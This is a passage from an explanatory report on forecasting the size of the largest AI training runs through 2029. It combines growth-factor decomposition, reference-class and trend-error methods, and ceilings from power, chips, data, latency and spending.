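| Product of the three | 3.65 | | 0.562 | 100% | 48 |

The shares come from logarithms because the factors multiply. Adding percentages doesn't work: growth of 69%, 41% and 53% adds up to 163%, but the product grows by 265%. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition,

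log(1.69 × 1.41 × 1.53) = log 1.69 + log 1.41 + log 1.53

so each factor's share is its own logarithm divided by the total. For the number of chips that is 0.228 ÷ 0.562, or 41%. (The three shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) A factor's share of past growth is different from its share of the uncertainty about the future, which a later section calls its variance share.

The number of chips contributed most. Its share rose to about 48% when Epoch AI looked only at the five largest models at each point, which is closer to the running question. The trend in chip speed is the least smooth, because speed jumps with each new generation of chips. Starting the data in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth rate for chip speed from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year.

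The number of chips in a leading run grew 1.69-fold a year and their speed 1.41-fold, so the run's computing power grew about 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* compares this with growth of 2.3-fold a year in the world's stock of Nvidia chips. One run's share of the world's chips, a factor in the world-supply formula, therefore hardly changed. Training compute grew faster than the supply of chips mainly because developers trained for longer.

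Splitting the growth into factors also shows what a trend would require, which a single trend line for total compute would hide. If training time kept growing 1.53-fold a year, runs would lengthen from 100 days today to almost a year by the end of 2029. Epoch AI has separately estimated slower growth of 1.4-fold a year for leading language models since 2020. It also argues, from the inside view, that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

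### Checking the product against the trend

Multiplying the three slopes gives growth of 3.65-fold a year. Epoch AI fitted a line directly to training compute and got 4.17-fold. Over three years, these rates compound to 48-fold and 73-fold, so a forecaster who multiplied the slopes would be a third below the direct trend.

The cause is missing data. Epoch AI knows the chip count for some models and the training time for others, so it fitted each slope to a somewhat different set of models. If developers did not disclose the length of their longest recent runs, the fitted trend in training time would be too flat, even if every published figure was correct.

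The problem disappears when every factor is available for the same models. For each model, the logarithm of the product is then the sum of the three logarithms, so the slope of the product's logarithm is the sum of the three slopes. Epoch AI multiplied the factors for the models that had all three and fitted a line to the results, which gave growth of 4.27-fold a year. This is close to the direct estimate of 4.17, and the difference is well within what chance could produce (90% interval −0.4 to 0.7).

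Utilization cannot explain why the three-factor product of the separate slopes, 3.65, falls short of 4.27, because both figures leave it out. Utilization has risen about 1.1-fold a year, so including it would raise the product to 3.65 × 1.1 = 4.0, most of the way to 4.17.

The check is only partly independent, because many of the training compute figures in the database were calculated by multiplying chips, speed, utilization and time, so they will match the product of those factors. Agreement is more informative for models whose compute Epoch AI calculated from their design and training data, the method it prefers when it has enough information.

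The money formula has a similar problem. The cost of a run already reflects its length, so growth in training costs times growth in performance per dollar should equal growth in training compute. Epoch AI's yearly multiples give 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2, close to the fivefold trend. But researchers often calculate the cost of a run from its training compute, as Denain and Wu did, which makes the match partly circular. The two trends also cover different years.

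For the running question, the separate slopes help divide up the growth, but the direct trend better measures its size. Even with the direct trend, the choice of sample matters more than the missing data. The rate of 4.17-fold a year comes from the ten largest models of any kind since 2018 and gives 73-fold growth over three years. The trend for leading language models is fivefold a year, which gives 125-fold over the same period.

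### Tests for a good factor

A factor should be better known than the whole, which was also one of MacGregor and Armstrong's conditions for splitting. Most of these factors don't meet that condition when judged by past trends. Epoch AI's 90th percentile for growth in total training compute is 1.24 times its 10th (4.62 against 3.74). The same ratio is 1.27 for the number of chips and 1.25 for training time, so Epoch AI knows both growth rates slightly less precisely than the total's. Only the growth in speed per chip, at 1.09, is clearly better known. The case for splitting therefore has to rest on what a forecaster knows about each factor's future, such as the chips Nvidia has announced or the data centers already under construction.

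The forecaster must also be able to measure the factor, both when making the forecast and after the outcome is known. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centers for the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025 (0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts), and Epoch AI converted those figures into numbers of chips. No comparable series exists for the share of its chips that OpenAI uses in its largest training run.

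Factors should also depend only weakly on one another. Newer chips are faster but cost more, so a company with a fixed budget buys fewer of them. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost in 2016, for roughly 200 times the performance. A forecaster who assumes much faster chips should reconsider how many the company will buy. The world stock of chips and the company's share of it are also linked, because a large enough order from one company leads manufacturers to produce more. Some dependence is unavoidable, but the forecaster has to allow for it when multiplying the ranges.

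Double counting is the easiest mistake to make, and checking the units often doesn't reveal it. A stock measured in H100-equivalents already includes improvements in chip speed. Multiplying its growth by another 1.41 a year for faster chips would make a three-year forecast 2.8 times too high. The units would still cancel, because a growth multiple has no units.

### When to stop splitting

Every factor has causes of its own, so the splitting could go on forever. Sometimes the factors at the next level down shouldn't be multiplied together. Dean based the growth in chip production on wafers, packaging and memory. Each chip needs all three, so output depends on whichever is scarcest, and the forecast should use the smallest of the three growth rates. Wafers were plentiful enough to ignore. Dean expected packaging and memory capacity each to double every year, then divided by 1.2 because the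 work was getting harder, which gives annual growth of about 1.65 times.

A forecaster should stop splitting factors when the next split would add only guesses or could hardly change the answer. Utilization, for example, is not worth splitting into delays from memory and delays from the network. Epoch AI had estimates of utilization for only 22 models, found that it accounted for about 7% of growth, and left it out of the main analysis. It matters even less when the answer is a multiple, because any factor that stays the same between 2026 and 2029 cancels out. Even a rise from 30% to 50%, the whole of the usual range, would multiply the answer by only 1.7.

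The share of world compute used in one run is worth splitting again, into the company's share of world compute and the portion of its chips used for that run. The evidence is much stronger for one than for the other, and a single combined guess would hide which one is uncertain. The running question then has a workable set of factors: the growth of the world's computing stock, the change in the leading company's share of it, the change in the portion given to one run, and the change in training time. Utilization is held constant unless there is a reason to expect it to change. The hardware formula can serve as a check, but both versions use the same training time, so an error in it would affect them equally.

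## The outside view: forecasting from comparable cases

After choosing the factors, the forecaster can estimate them individually or estimate the overall outcome. The forecaster starts with the outside view, which uses a record of similar cases and doesn't require a theory of chips or data centers.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo described the outside view in a 1993 paper, using a story from Kahneman's own work. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a high-school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long the remaining work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's expert in curriculum development how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert also thought this team was slightly weaker than most. The team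 carried on and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

The expert had known all this when writing down an estimate of 30 months or less, but hadn't thought to use it. Kahneman later wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that a figure like the expert's second answer is a "baseline prediction", the prediction someone would make if they knew only the case's category.

### Reference class forecasting

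Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out a procedure for taking the outside view, called reference class forecasting:

1. Choose a class of similar past cases, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new case in the distribution.

Flyvbjerg applied the outside view to the cost of transport projects in Britain. For roads, he took 172 completed projects and measured how far each had exceeded its budget. Half had overrun by 15% or less, and 80% by 32% or less. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget should therefore add 32% to the estimated cost. Flyvbjerg calls this an uplift.

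| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

The first practical use was in 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for things going wrong, for a total of about £320 million. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that the reference class contained 46 comparable rail projects. Using the rail uplifts, the reviewers added 40% to the base cost for a 50% chance of staying within budget, which gave £357 million, and 57% for an 80% chance, which gave £400 million.

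This class consists of past forecasting errors. The planner still starts from the engineers' estimate of this tram line, then corrects it using the errors in earlier estimates. A forecaster can correct a trend line in the same way, using the errors in earlier trend lines.

Flyvbjerg admits two limits that matter for AI. A good reference class is harder to find for a new and unfamiliar technology, and a forecast based on past cases may fail to predict an outcome more extreme than any of them.

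### Tests of the method

Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 large transport projects approved after that date with a government review of 50 earlier public projects. The average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5%.

Adding an uplift to every budget is bound to reduce overruns, so a better test is calibration, or whether projects stay within budget as often as planners intended. British planners aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of their 39 projects did. With so few projects, the difference could easily be due to chance. American planners, who used computer simulations instead of uplifts, aimed for 70% but achieved 53% on 68 projects, a shortfall too large to attribute to chance.

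Individual forecasts were still imprecise. The British results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. The before-and-after comparison is also rough, because the earlier review covered more kinds of project. Park's data leave out canceled projects and any cost increases before final approval.

Evidence on probability forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It won a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, and the researchers randomly chose some of them for training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. The training covered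 comparison classes, another name for reference classes, along with several other principles, so this result doesn't show which of them helped.

The volunteers also labeled their explanations with the principles they had used. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that comparison classes were the only principle with a significant positive link to accuracy. But Kokotajlo suggests that questions with a good comparison class may be easier, which could also explain the link. Like the tournament results, the small gains that language models made from base-rate prompts are only tentative evidence that using comparable cases improves forecasts.

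Most of the tournament's questions concerned events less than a year away. An earlier tournament of Tetlock's, which ran from 1987 to 2003, covered longer periods. Simple extrapolations of past trends beat every group of human experts in that tournament, and the experts' accuracy fell toward chance at about five years. This somewhat supports starting a three-year forecast from a trend.

### The record's own past growth

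The most obvious reference class for the running question is earlier growth in the same record. Eight years of data contain only two separate three-year periods, so forecasters usually fit a trend to all the years and extend it. The result depends on which series they choose.

| Series | Yearly multiple | Multiple after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, ten largest models of any kind, since 2018 | 4.17 | 73 |
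| Training compute, leading language models, since 2020 | 5 | 125 |
| Training compute, OpenAI, GPT-4 to Astra | about 3 | 26 |
| Training compute, overall record, Grok 4 to Astra | about 1.8 | 6 |
| World stock of AI computing power, since 2022 | 3.3 | 36 |
| AI computing power sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 16 |

The first two rows are Epoch AI's two trends, which use different samples of models. The fourth row covers only 14 months, from xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 to Astra in September 2026. Astra used about twice as much compute as Grok 4, so the compute record grew much more slowly over that period than in either trend.

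The last two rows measure the supply of chips, which is relevant because one run's share of the world's chips has hardly changed. The figure for the total stock comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and the figure for new sales comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow toward the same rate, because recent sales will come to make up most of the stock. The stock's 3.3-fold yearly growth is therefore probably too high for a forecast.

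The growth rate also depends on the unit. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. The running question is about operations, so the 4.6-fold figure doesn't apply to it.

The growth rate of new sales can also change suddenly. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year, according to Epoch AI. Since 2024 it has grown 2.5-fold a year. Extending the 2023 rate for two and a half years would have given a forecast of 88-fold growth (6^2.5), about nine times too high, since growth at the actual rate was about tenfold (2.5^2.5).

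### How far trend forecasts miss

Estimating how often trends break requires many cases. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling, which ranged from transistors to Japanese beer. For each one, they made forecasts from past dates by extending the average change of the previous five years, then compared those forecasts with the actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

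Their model is a random walk with drift. Let *y* be the natural logarithm of the quantity. Each year it changes by a steady amount, called the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation *s*:

next year's *y* = this year's *y* + drift + shock

Shocks last in this model, so after a bad year, growth resumes from the lower level. An ordinary trend line instead predicts a return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods. For the running question, that means starting from Astra's actual size, even though that is below the trend since Grok 4.

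A forecaster who estimates the drift from the past *m* years and looks *h* years ahead can go wrong in two ways. First, there will be *h* new shocks. If they are independent, their variances add up to *h* × *s*². Second, the estimated drift is itself an average over *m* noisy years, so its variance is *s*²/*m*. The forecast multiplies the error in the drift by *h*, which multiplies its variance by *h*². Adding the two gives

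error variance = *s*²(*h* + *h*²/*m*)

The second term grows faster, so a short record does the most damage to long forecasts.

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that unusually good years tend to follow good ones and bad years tend to follow bad ones. When they added autocorrelation to the model, the predicted errors matched the real ones well for nearly every horizon up to 20 years. The errors also shrank as *m* grew, up to the 16 years in their main test, which is a reason to use a long record rather than only the latest few years.

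More information about a technology doesn't necessarily make a forecast much more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on trends over time with forecasts that also use cumulative production. Including production made the forecasts only slightly more accurate, and both kinds usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

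For the running question, *h* is 3, and the trend since 2018 gives an *m* of 8. The yearly noise *s* is harder to pin down, because the record has few points. But Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also noisier, and one of the curves they fitted to this pattern is

*s* = 0.507 × (yearly growth in natural logarithms)^0.72

Growth of 4.17-fold a year is 1.43 in natural logarithms, so *s* is about 0.65. In roughly two years out of three, growth would then be between 2.2-fold and 8-fold. The error variance is

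0.65² × (3 + 9/8) ≈ 1.74

The standard deviation is the square root of that variance, 1.32. An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations, or 1.69, on each side of the median, and *e* to the power 1.69 is 5.4. Dividing and multiplying the median of 73 by 5.4 gives a range of about 13 to 390. Farmer and Lafond's full formula for autocorrelation raises the variance by 57% here and widens the range to about 9 to 600.

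Epoch AI's 80% interval for the past growth rate, 3.74 to 4.62, would give a range of only 52 to 99, because it leaves out the chance that growth will depart from the trend.

The wide range is uncertain because the noise estimate comes from other technologies. The fastest of them, DNA sequencing, improved 2.3-fold a year, so a series growing 4.17-fold a year lies well outside the data. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a straight line to the same pattern, which gives an *s* of 1.1 and a range of about 4 to 1,300 even before the correction for autocorrelation. They also studied costs, whereas the size of the largest run depends on how much a company decides to spend.

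We can check the formula against the slope that broke. At the end of 2023, a forecaster had one year of data on the new growth rate, so *m* was 1, and *h* was 2.5. The term for uncertainty in the slope is then 6.25, and the term for future shocks is 2.5. With the same curve for *s*, the standard deviation is about 2.3. The forecast missed by a factor of nine, or 2.2 in natural logarithms, so a properly calculated range would have included the outcome.

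### How long fast growth lasts

A third class of comparable cases is earlier runs of fast growth. Farmer and Lafond's data include five technologies that improved by at least 40% a year on average. In the table, improvement means the increase in how much a dollar buys, and the totals are calculated from the yearly rates.

| Technology | Yearly multiple | Years of data | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
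| Transistors | 1.6 | 38 | about 100 million-fold |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 1.6 | 37 | about 10 million-fold |
| Hard disks | 1.8 | 20 | about 60,000-fold |
| DNA sequencing | 2.3 | 13 | about 24,000-fold |
| Laser diodes | 1.4 | 13 | about 75-fold |

Each series covers only the years with available data, so the improvement may have lasted longer than the series shows. The averages can also hide slow periods. Even so, fast improvement has sometimes lasted for decades.

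Training compute has had a short run of growth measured in years, but a long one measured in orders of magnitude. OpenAI's training compute grew about 56 million-fold in the eight years between GPT-1 and Astra. That is a shorter period than any run in the table, but more growth than anything in it except transistors. A forecaster who counts years would expect plenty more growth, while one who counts orders of magnitude would expect it to end soon. To choose between these measures, a forecaster needs a theory of what stops growth, which the reference class doesn't provide.

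Another set of cases suggests that fast growth tends to be brief. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used catalogs of electronic components to track the best products on 29 measures, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They counted a year as a substantial advance if the best products improved by more than about 26%. 78% of these advances lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the total gain on average.

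Some of that concentration comes from the selection, because every period had to begin with a large gain. Training compute is also an unusual member of this class after eight years of roughly fourfold growth. The study is better evidence that progress is uneven, so the timing of one or two large training runs could decide the result at the end of 2029. M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried adding data on competition and the range of products on sale for 204 measures, but this did not improve forecasts based on each measure's own history.

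### The dispute over choosing a class

The method's weak point is that someone has to decide which cases count as similar. In *Multitudinous outside views*, David Manheim, who forecast in Tetlock's tournament, considers how to estimate how long Kim Jong Un will live. A forecaster could use North Korean men of the same age, the Kim family, or dictators in general. The closest match might be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Qaddafi was killed after giving up a nuclear program, but that class has only one member. Manheim concludes that every reference class depends on a model of the world. A demographer and a political scientist will choose different classes because they have different ideas about what keeps a dictator alive.

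Two people can therefore each defend their answer by choosing a reference class that supports it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis" in a passage that Kokotajlo quotes. He thinks a good theory of the causes is better than any outside view in many such disputes. He also proposed treating the comparison as only an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another.

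In a 2019 review, Kokotajlo recommended using the outside view far more than comes naturally, but two years later wanted people to stop using the term. By then they were applying it to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, gut feelings about how likely something was, and suspicion of any claim that sounded like science fiction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The tournament evidence supported reference classes, but the other methods gained credibility from sharing the label. Kokotajlo recommended naming the actual method each time and dropping "inside view" as well.

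Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, disagreed. In Garfinkel's experience, people usually made clear which kind of outside view they meant. Garfinkel thought that critics who believed people relied too much on outside views should say so directly instead of banning the phrase. Garfinkel preferred a smaller change, from "the outside view" to "an outside view", because there is always more than one.

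Garfinkel also gave a case in which a loose reference class would have helped. Some people had argued that AI had recently become as intelligent as an insect, so human-level AI might arrive once computers matched the human brain. But well-known researchers had made similar insect comparisons decades before, which was a reason to distrust the new one, even though the earlier cases were not close matches. Garfinkel acknowledged that loose classes had also misled people, as in the slow early reaction to Covid.

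The two disagree more about vocabulary than about forecasting. Both want the forecaster to say which cases are in the class and why, which is easy for the running question. Yudkowsky's test is harder to pass, because training compute has grown much faster than any cost in Farmer and Lafond's data has fallen. Those technologies are therefore a better guide to the size of forecast errors than to the rate of growth.

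Manheim advises consulting many reference classes, but the forecaster must still decide how much weight to give each one. A reader offered $100 for a solution to this problem. Manheim replied that weights are better than nothing, but that a useful model comes first. With stock prices, for example, the forecaster can assume a random walk and use similar stocks only to estimate how much the price will vary. Farmer and Lafond's method does much the same for technology.

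### An outside-view forecast

The trend since 2018, which gives a median of 73, is the best starting point because longer records gave smaller errors in Farmer and Lafond's tests. The slower growth between Grok 4 and Astra, 1.8-fold a year, is a reason to lower that forecast. In natural logarithms, it is 0.83 below the trend. Farmer and Lafond's best-fitting model implies a correlation of 0.45 between one year's departure from the trend and the next, so growth in the coming year should fall short of the trend by about 0.37 (0.45 × 0.83). That multiplies the three-year forecast by 0.69 and lowers the median to about 50. The autocorrelation they measured directly in the individual series was weaker, and would put the median nearer 60.

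With autocorrelation, the 80% range extended a factor of about eight on either side of the median, so a median of 50 gives a range of roughly 6 to 400. Most of the reference classes in this section give an answer within that range, including both of Epoch AI's trends and both measures of chip supply. To narrow the range, a forecaster has to look at what could speed up or stop this particular run of growth.

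## The inside view: forecasting from causes and limits

An inside view starts from what makes the quantity grow. For each factor, the forecaster works out what drives it, what would stop it, and when that would happen. If the factor grows by a steady multiple *g* each year, the last step is a short calculation:

years until the limit = log(limit ÷ current value) ÷ log *g*

Developers have made training runs longer because this lets them train larger models on the same chips. But chips and algorithms improve while a run is in progress, so a rival who starts later can finish with a better model. If runs now take 100 days and stop being worthwhile at about nine months, growth of 1.53-fold a year would reach that limit in 2.3 years (log 2.7 ÷ log 1.53), in the spring of 2029. Growth may stop sooner, since *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report that Google DeepMind commissioned, cites reports that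 leading runs have settled at around two months.

### Four ceilings for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated in 2024 the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by the end of the decade. The largest runs at the time took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The limits were electric power, chip production, training data, and latency, which is the unavoidable delay as a model processes each batch of data. All four apply to every run, so the lowest limit determines the maximum size. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the ranges.

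| Limit | Ceiling, 80% range (FLOP) | Midpoint on a log scale | Multiple of today's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 20 to 2,000 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 7 × 10²⁹ | 100 to 5,000 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3.5 × 10³⁰ | 60 to 200,000 |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 1.7 × 10³¹ | 3,000 to 100,000 |

The power estimate begins with the capacity of all US data centers, about 40 gigawatts in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to about 90 gigawatts by 2030. Ordinary computing would need 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the largest company would have a third of the AI capacity and could put 80% of its share into one training run, which gives 8 gigawatts.

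To turn gigawatts into FLOP, the forecaster needs the power draw of a chip. An H100 draws 700 watts, but with its share of servers, networking and cooling the figure is about 1,700. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030 and developers to train with 8-bit numbers, at which an H100 performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilization for 180 days, 8 gigawatts would support

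(8 × 10⁹ ÷ 1,700) × 4 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (180 × 86,400) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP

This estimate is sensitive to the assumed growth in total capacity, because AI's power is what remains after subtracting other uses. AI would have about 11 gigawatts if total capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, and about 59 if it grew 20%. This helps explain why Epoch AI's range for the power available to one run is 2 to 45 gigawatts.

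A single site was unlikely to supply more than 5 gigawatts, so an 8-gigawatt training run would have to be spread over several data centers. Epoch AI estimated that sites on an 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber around the United States would need about 0.11 seconds to exchange each update to the model. That delay would still allow about 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Cable capacity was a tighter limit, at 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP or more, but companies can lay more cable.

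Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30–100% a year, limited by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. It expected the performance of new chips to grow by 44% a year. Its central estimate was that one developer could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to a training run. At 40% utilization, these chips would perform 9 × 10²⁹ operations in about 130 days.

The data ceiling comes from a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, which recommends about 20 tokens of training data for each parameter. By the formula for estimating compute from a model's design, a stock of *D* tokens supports

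6 × (*D* ÷ 20) × *D* = 0.3 × *D*² FLOP

The roughly 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web would support 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than the central estimate for power. Adding images, video and audio raises this limit by an uncertain amount. Epoch AI estimated the usable stock at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. Because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, that 50-fold range in data becomes a 2,500-fold range in compute.

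Latency matters because a model's layers have to work in sequence, and each batch has to wait for the one before:

shortest possible run = delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches

Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so beyond some size, training can't finish in time no matter how many chips the developer has. Under optimistic assumptions about the delays, Epoch AI found that the largest training run that could finish in nine months would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

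Power gives the lowest midpoint, and Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 200 times today's record, would probably be feasible by 2030. The deadline in the running question is a year earlier. With one year less of growth in power supply and chip efficiency, the same assumptions give about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 120 times the record. Both figures are estimates of what a developer could do if it was willing to pay. Epoch AI put the cost of the chips in the hundreds of billions of dollars and did not try to predict whether anyone would spend that much.

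### What has changed since 2024

The forecast for chips has held up well. Epoch AI's assumptions about production and performance implied that the computing power of new chips would grow between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold a year, and sales have grown 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require about 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide, if one developer could get a fifth of them. Companies had bought about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.6-fold a year, it will pass 100 million around September 2027. Growth may be slowing further, although Epoch AI cautions that the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

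The power estimate now looks too low. It implied that the largest company would have about 10 gigawatts for AI in 2030. OpenAI, which had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. Outside forecasts give OpenAI and Anthropic 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Newer forecasts for a single run are also above 8 gigawatts or have a range that includes it. Epoch AI projected about 10 gigawatts for the largest run of 2030 if growth continued at 2.1-fold a year, and a study with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, gave a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts.

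Individual sites are growing quickly too. The record for power capacity at one data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. In 100 days at 40% utilization, using 16-bit numbers, the whole site would perform 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times Astra's total. Under the same assumptions, Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, could perform 13 times Astra's total.

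So the hardware for a much larger run already exists. The record stays where it is because developers are using their chips for other things, not because of physical limits. The 2024 analysis assumed that one run could use 26% of the available chips or power (a third of the total, times 80%). By 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs were using about 2.5% of installed capacity. The study with EPRI found that training, experiments and serving users each took roughly a third of AI's power. Replacing the 80% with that third would cut the power ceiling by more than half.

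### Nesov's argument for a slowdown

Epoch AI did not include money as a limit in 2024. In *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov argued that spending on training systems can't keep growing at its recent rate beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. The costs in the table cover the whole system, including buildings and networking.

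| Year | Training system | Cost | Largest run it could support (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | projected | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | projected | $770 billion | |

Between 2024 and 2026, the cost rose 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov called borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thought probably couldn't happen without major new capabilities. Once spending stops rising, computing power can grow only as fast as the amount a dollar buys, about 1.4-fold a year, compared with 3.55-fold before. A 2,000-fold increase would then take about 22 years instead of six.

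The newer figure for chip performance per dollar, 1.49-fold a year, shortens the 22 years to 19. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66 gives 15 to 25 years. The slowdown is large across the interval, so the argument depends much more on when spending levels off than on the exact rate afterwards.

Spending has kept up with Nesov's projection so far. By mid-2026 the largest data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, had cost $35 billion, although it had less computing power than Nesov's 2026 system. The next step, a $140 billion system, also looks affordable. Over an assumed life of five years, it would cost $28 billion a year before electricity and interest. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The $770 billion system would cost $154 billion a year, roughly what OpenAI would spend in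 2027 if its compute budget tripled again.

Whether that continues depends on revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Partly because of such growth, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck, and cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion.

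The strain is clearer for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the large cloud companies made $156.1 billion of capital investments in the first quarter of 2026, and projects that the annual total will pass $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI also found that five of these companies were on course to invest more than their operations brought in, starting in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth has to be funded by borrowing, new shares or savings. A trillion dollars is nearly 1% of the world's annual output. If investment grew 2.35-fold a year from there, it would reach about 5% in 2029.

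That makes an industry-wide slowdown by 2029 quite likely, unless AI speeds up the whole economy. But one company's training system is a small part of the total, and it can keep growing for a while by taking a larger share. Even flat investment adds chips to the stock every year, and a developer can link old and new sites together.

Readers of Nesov's post objected that Nvidia's high profit margins might not last. Nesov replied that lower margins could cut a system's cost by about 60% at most, and only once, which would shorten the 22 years by 2.8. Another reader based the forecast on chip production instead of money and got long-run growth of 1.56 times a year, which is still a sharp slowdown.

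The running question ends in 2029, so a slowdown that starts after 2028 affects only the last year. Nesov's 2028 system could support a run 50 times as large as Astra. But Astra was only a quarter as large as the 2026 system could have supported, so a forecast has to allow for runs below the maximum. If developers keep using about a quarter of what such a system could support, the record grows 12.5-fold by 2028 ((5 × 10²⁸) ÷ (4 × 10²⁷)). One more year brings the total growth to about 18-fold if spending stops growing and about 44-fold if it doesn't.

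### The share ceiling

Another limit follows from the arithmetic of the world-supply formula. Suppose training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the world's computing stock grows 2.6-fold, as Epoch AI measured over a recent year, and neither run length nor utilization changes. The share used by the largest run must then grow by

5 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.92 times a year

If the share starts at an assumed 5% and grows 1.92-fold a year, it would pass 100% in about 4.6 years (log 20 ÷ log 1.92). On these assumptions, fivefold growth can't last beyond the middle of 2031, whatever happens to power, data or money.

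The practical limit is well below 100%, because other companies own chips and every developer has customers to serve. A starting point of 5% is probably too high, though. The made-up run of 100,000 B200 chips, close to Astra in size, would use about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 1% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. The table shows how much the answer depends on the starting point and the limit. The 26% limit comes from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis. The 10% limit is made up, and assumes a company that has a fifth of the world's chips and puts half of them into one run.

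| Share today | Share after three years | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach 26% | Years to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 3.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 2.5% | 18% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 36% | 1.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

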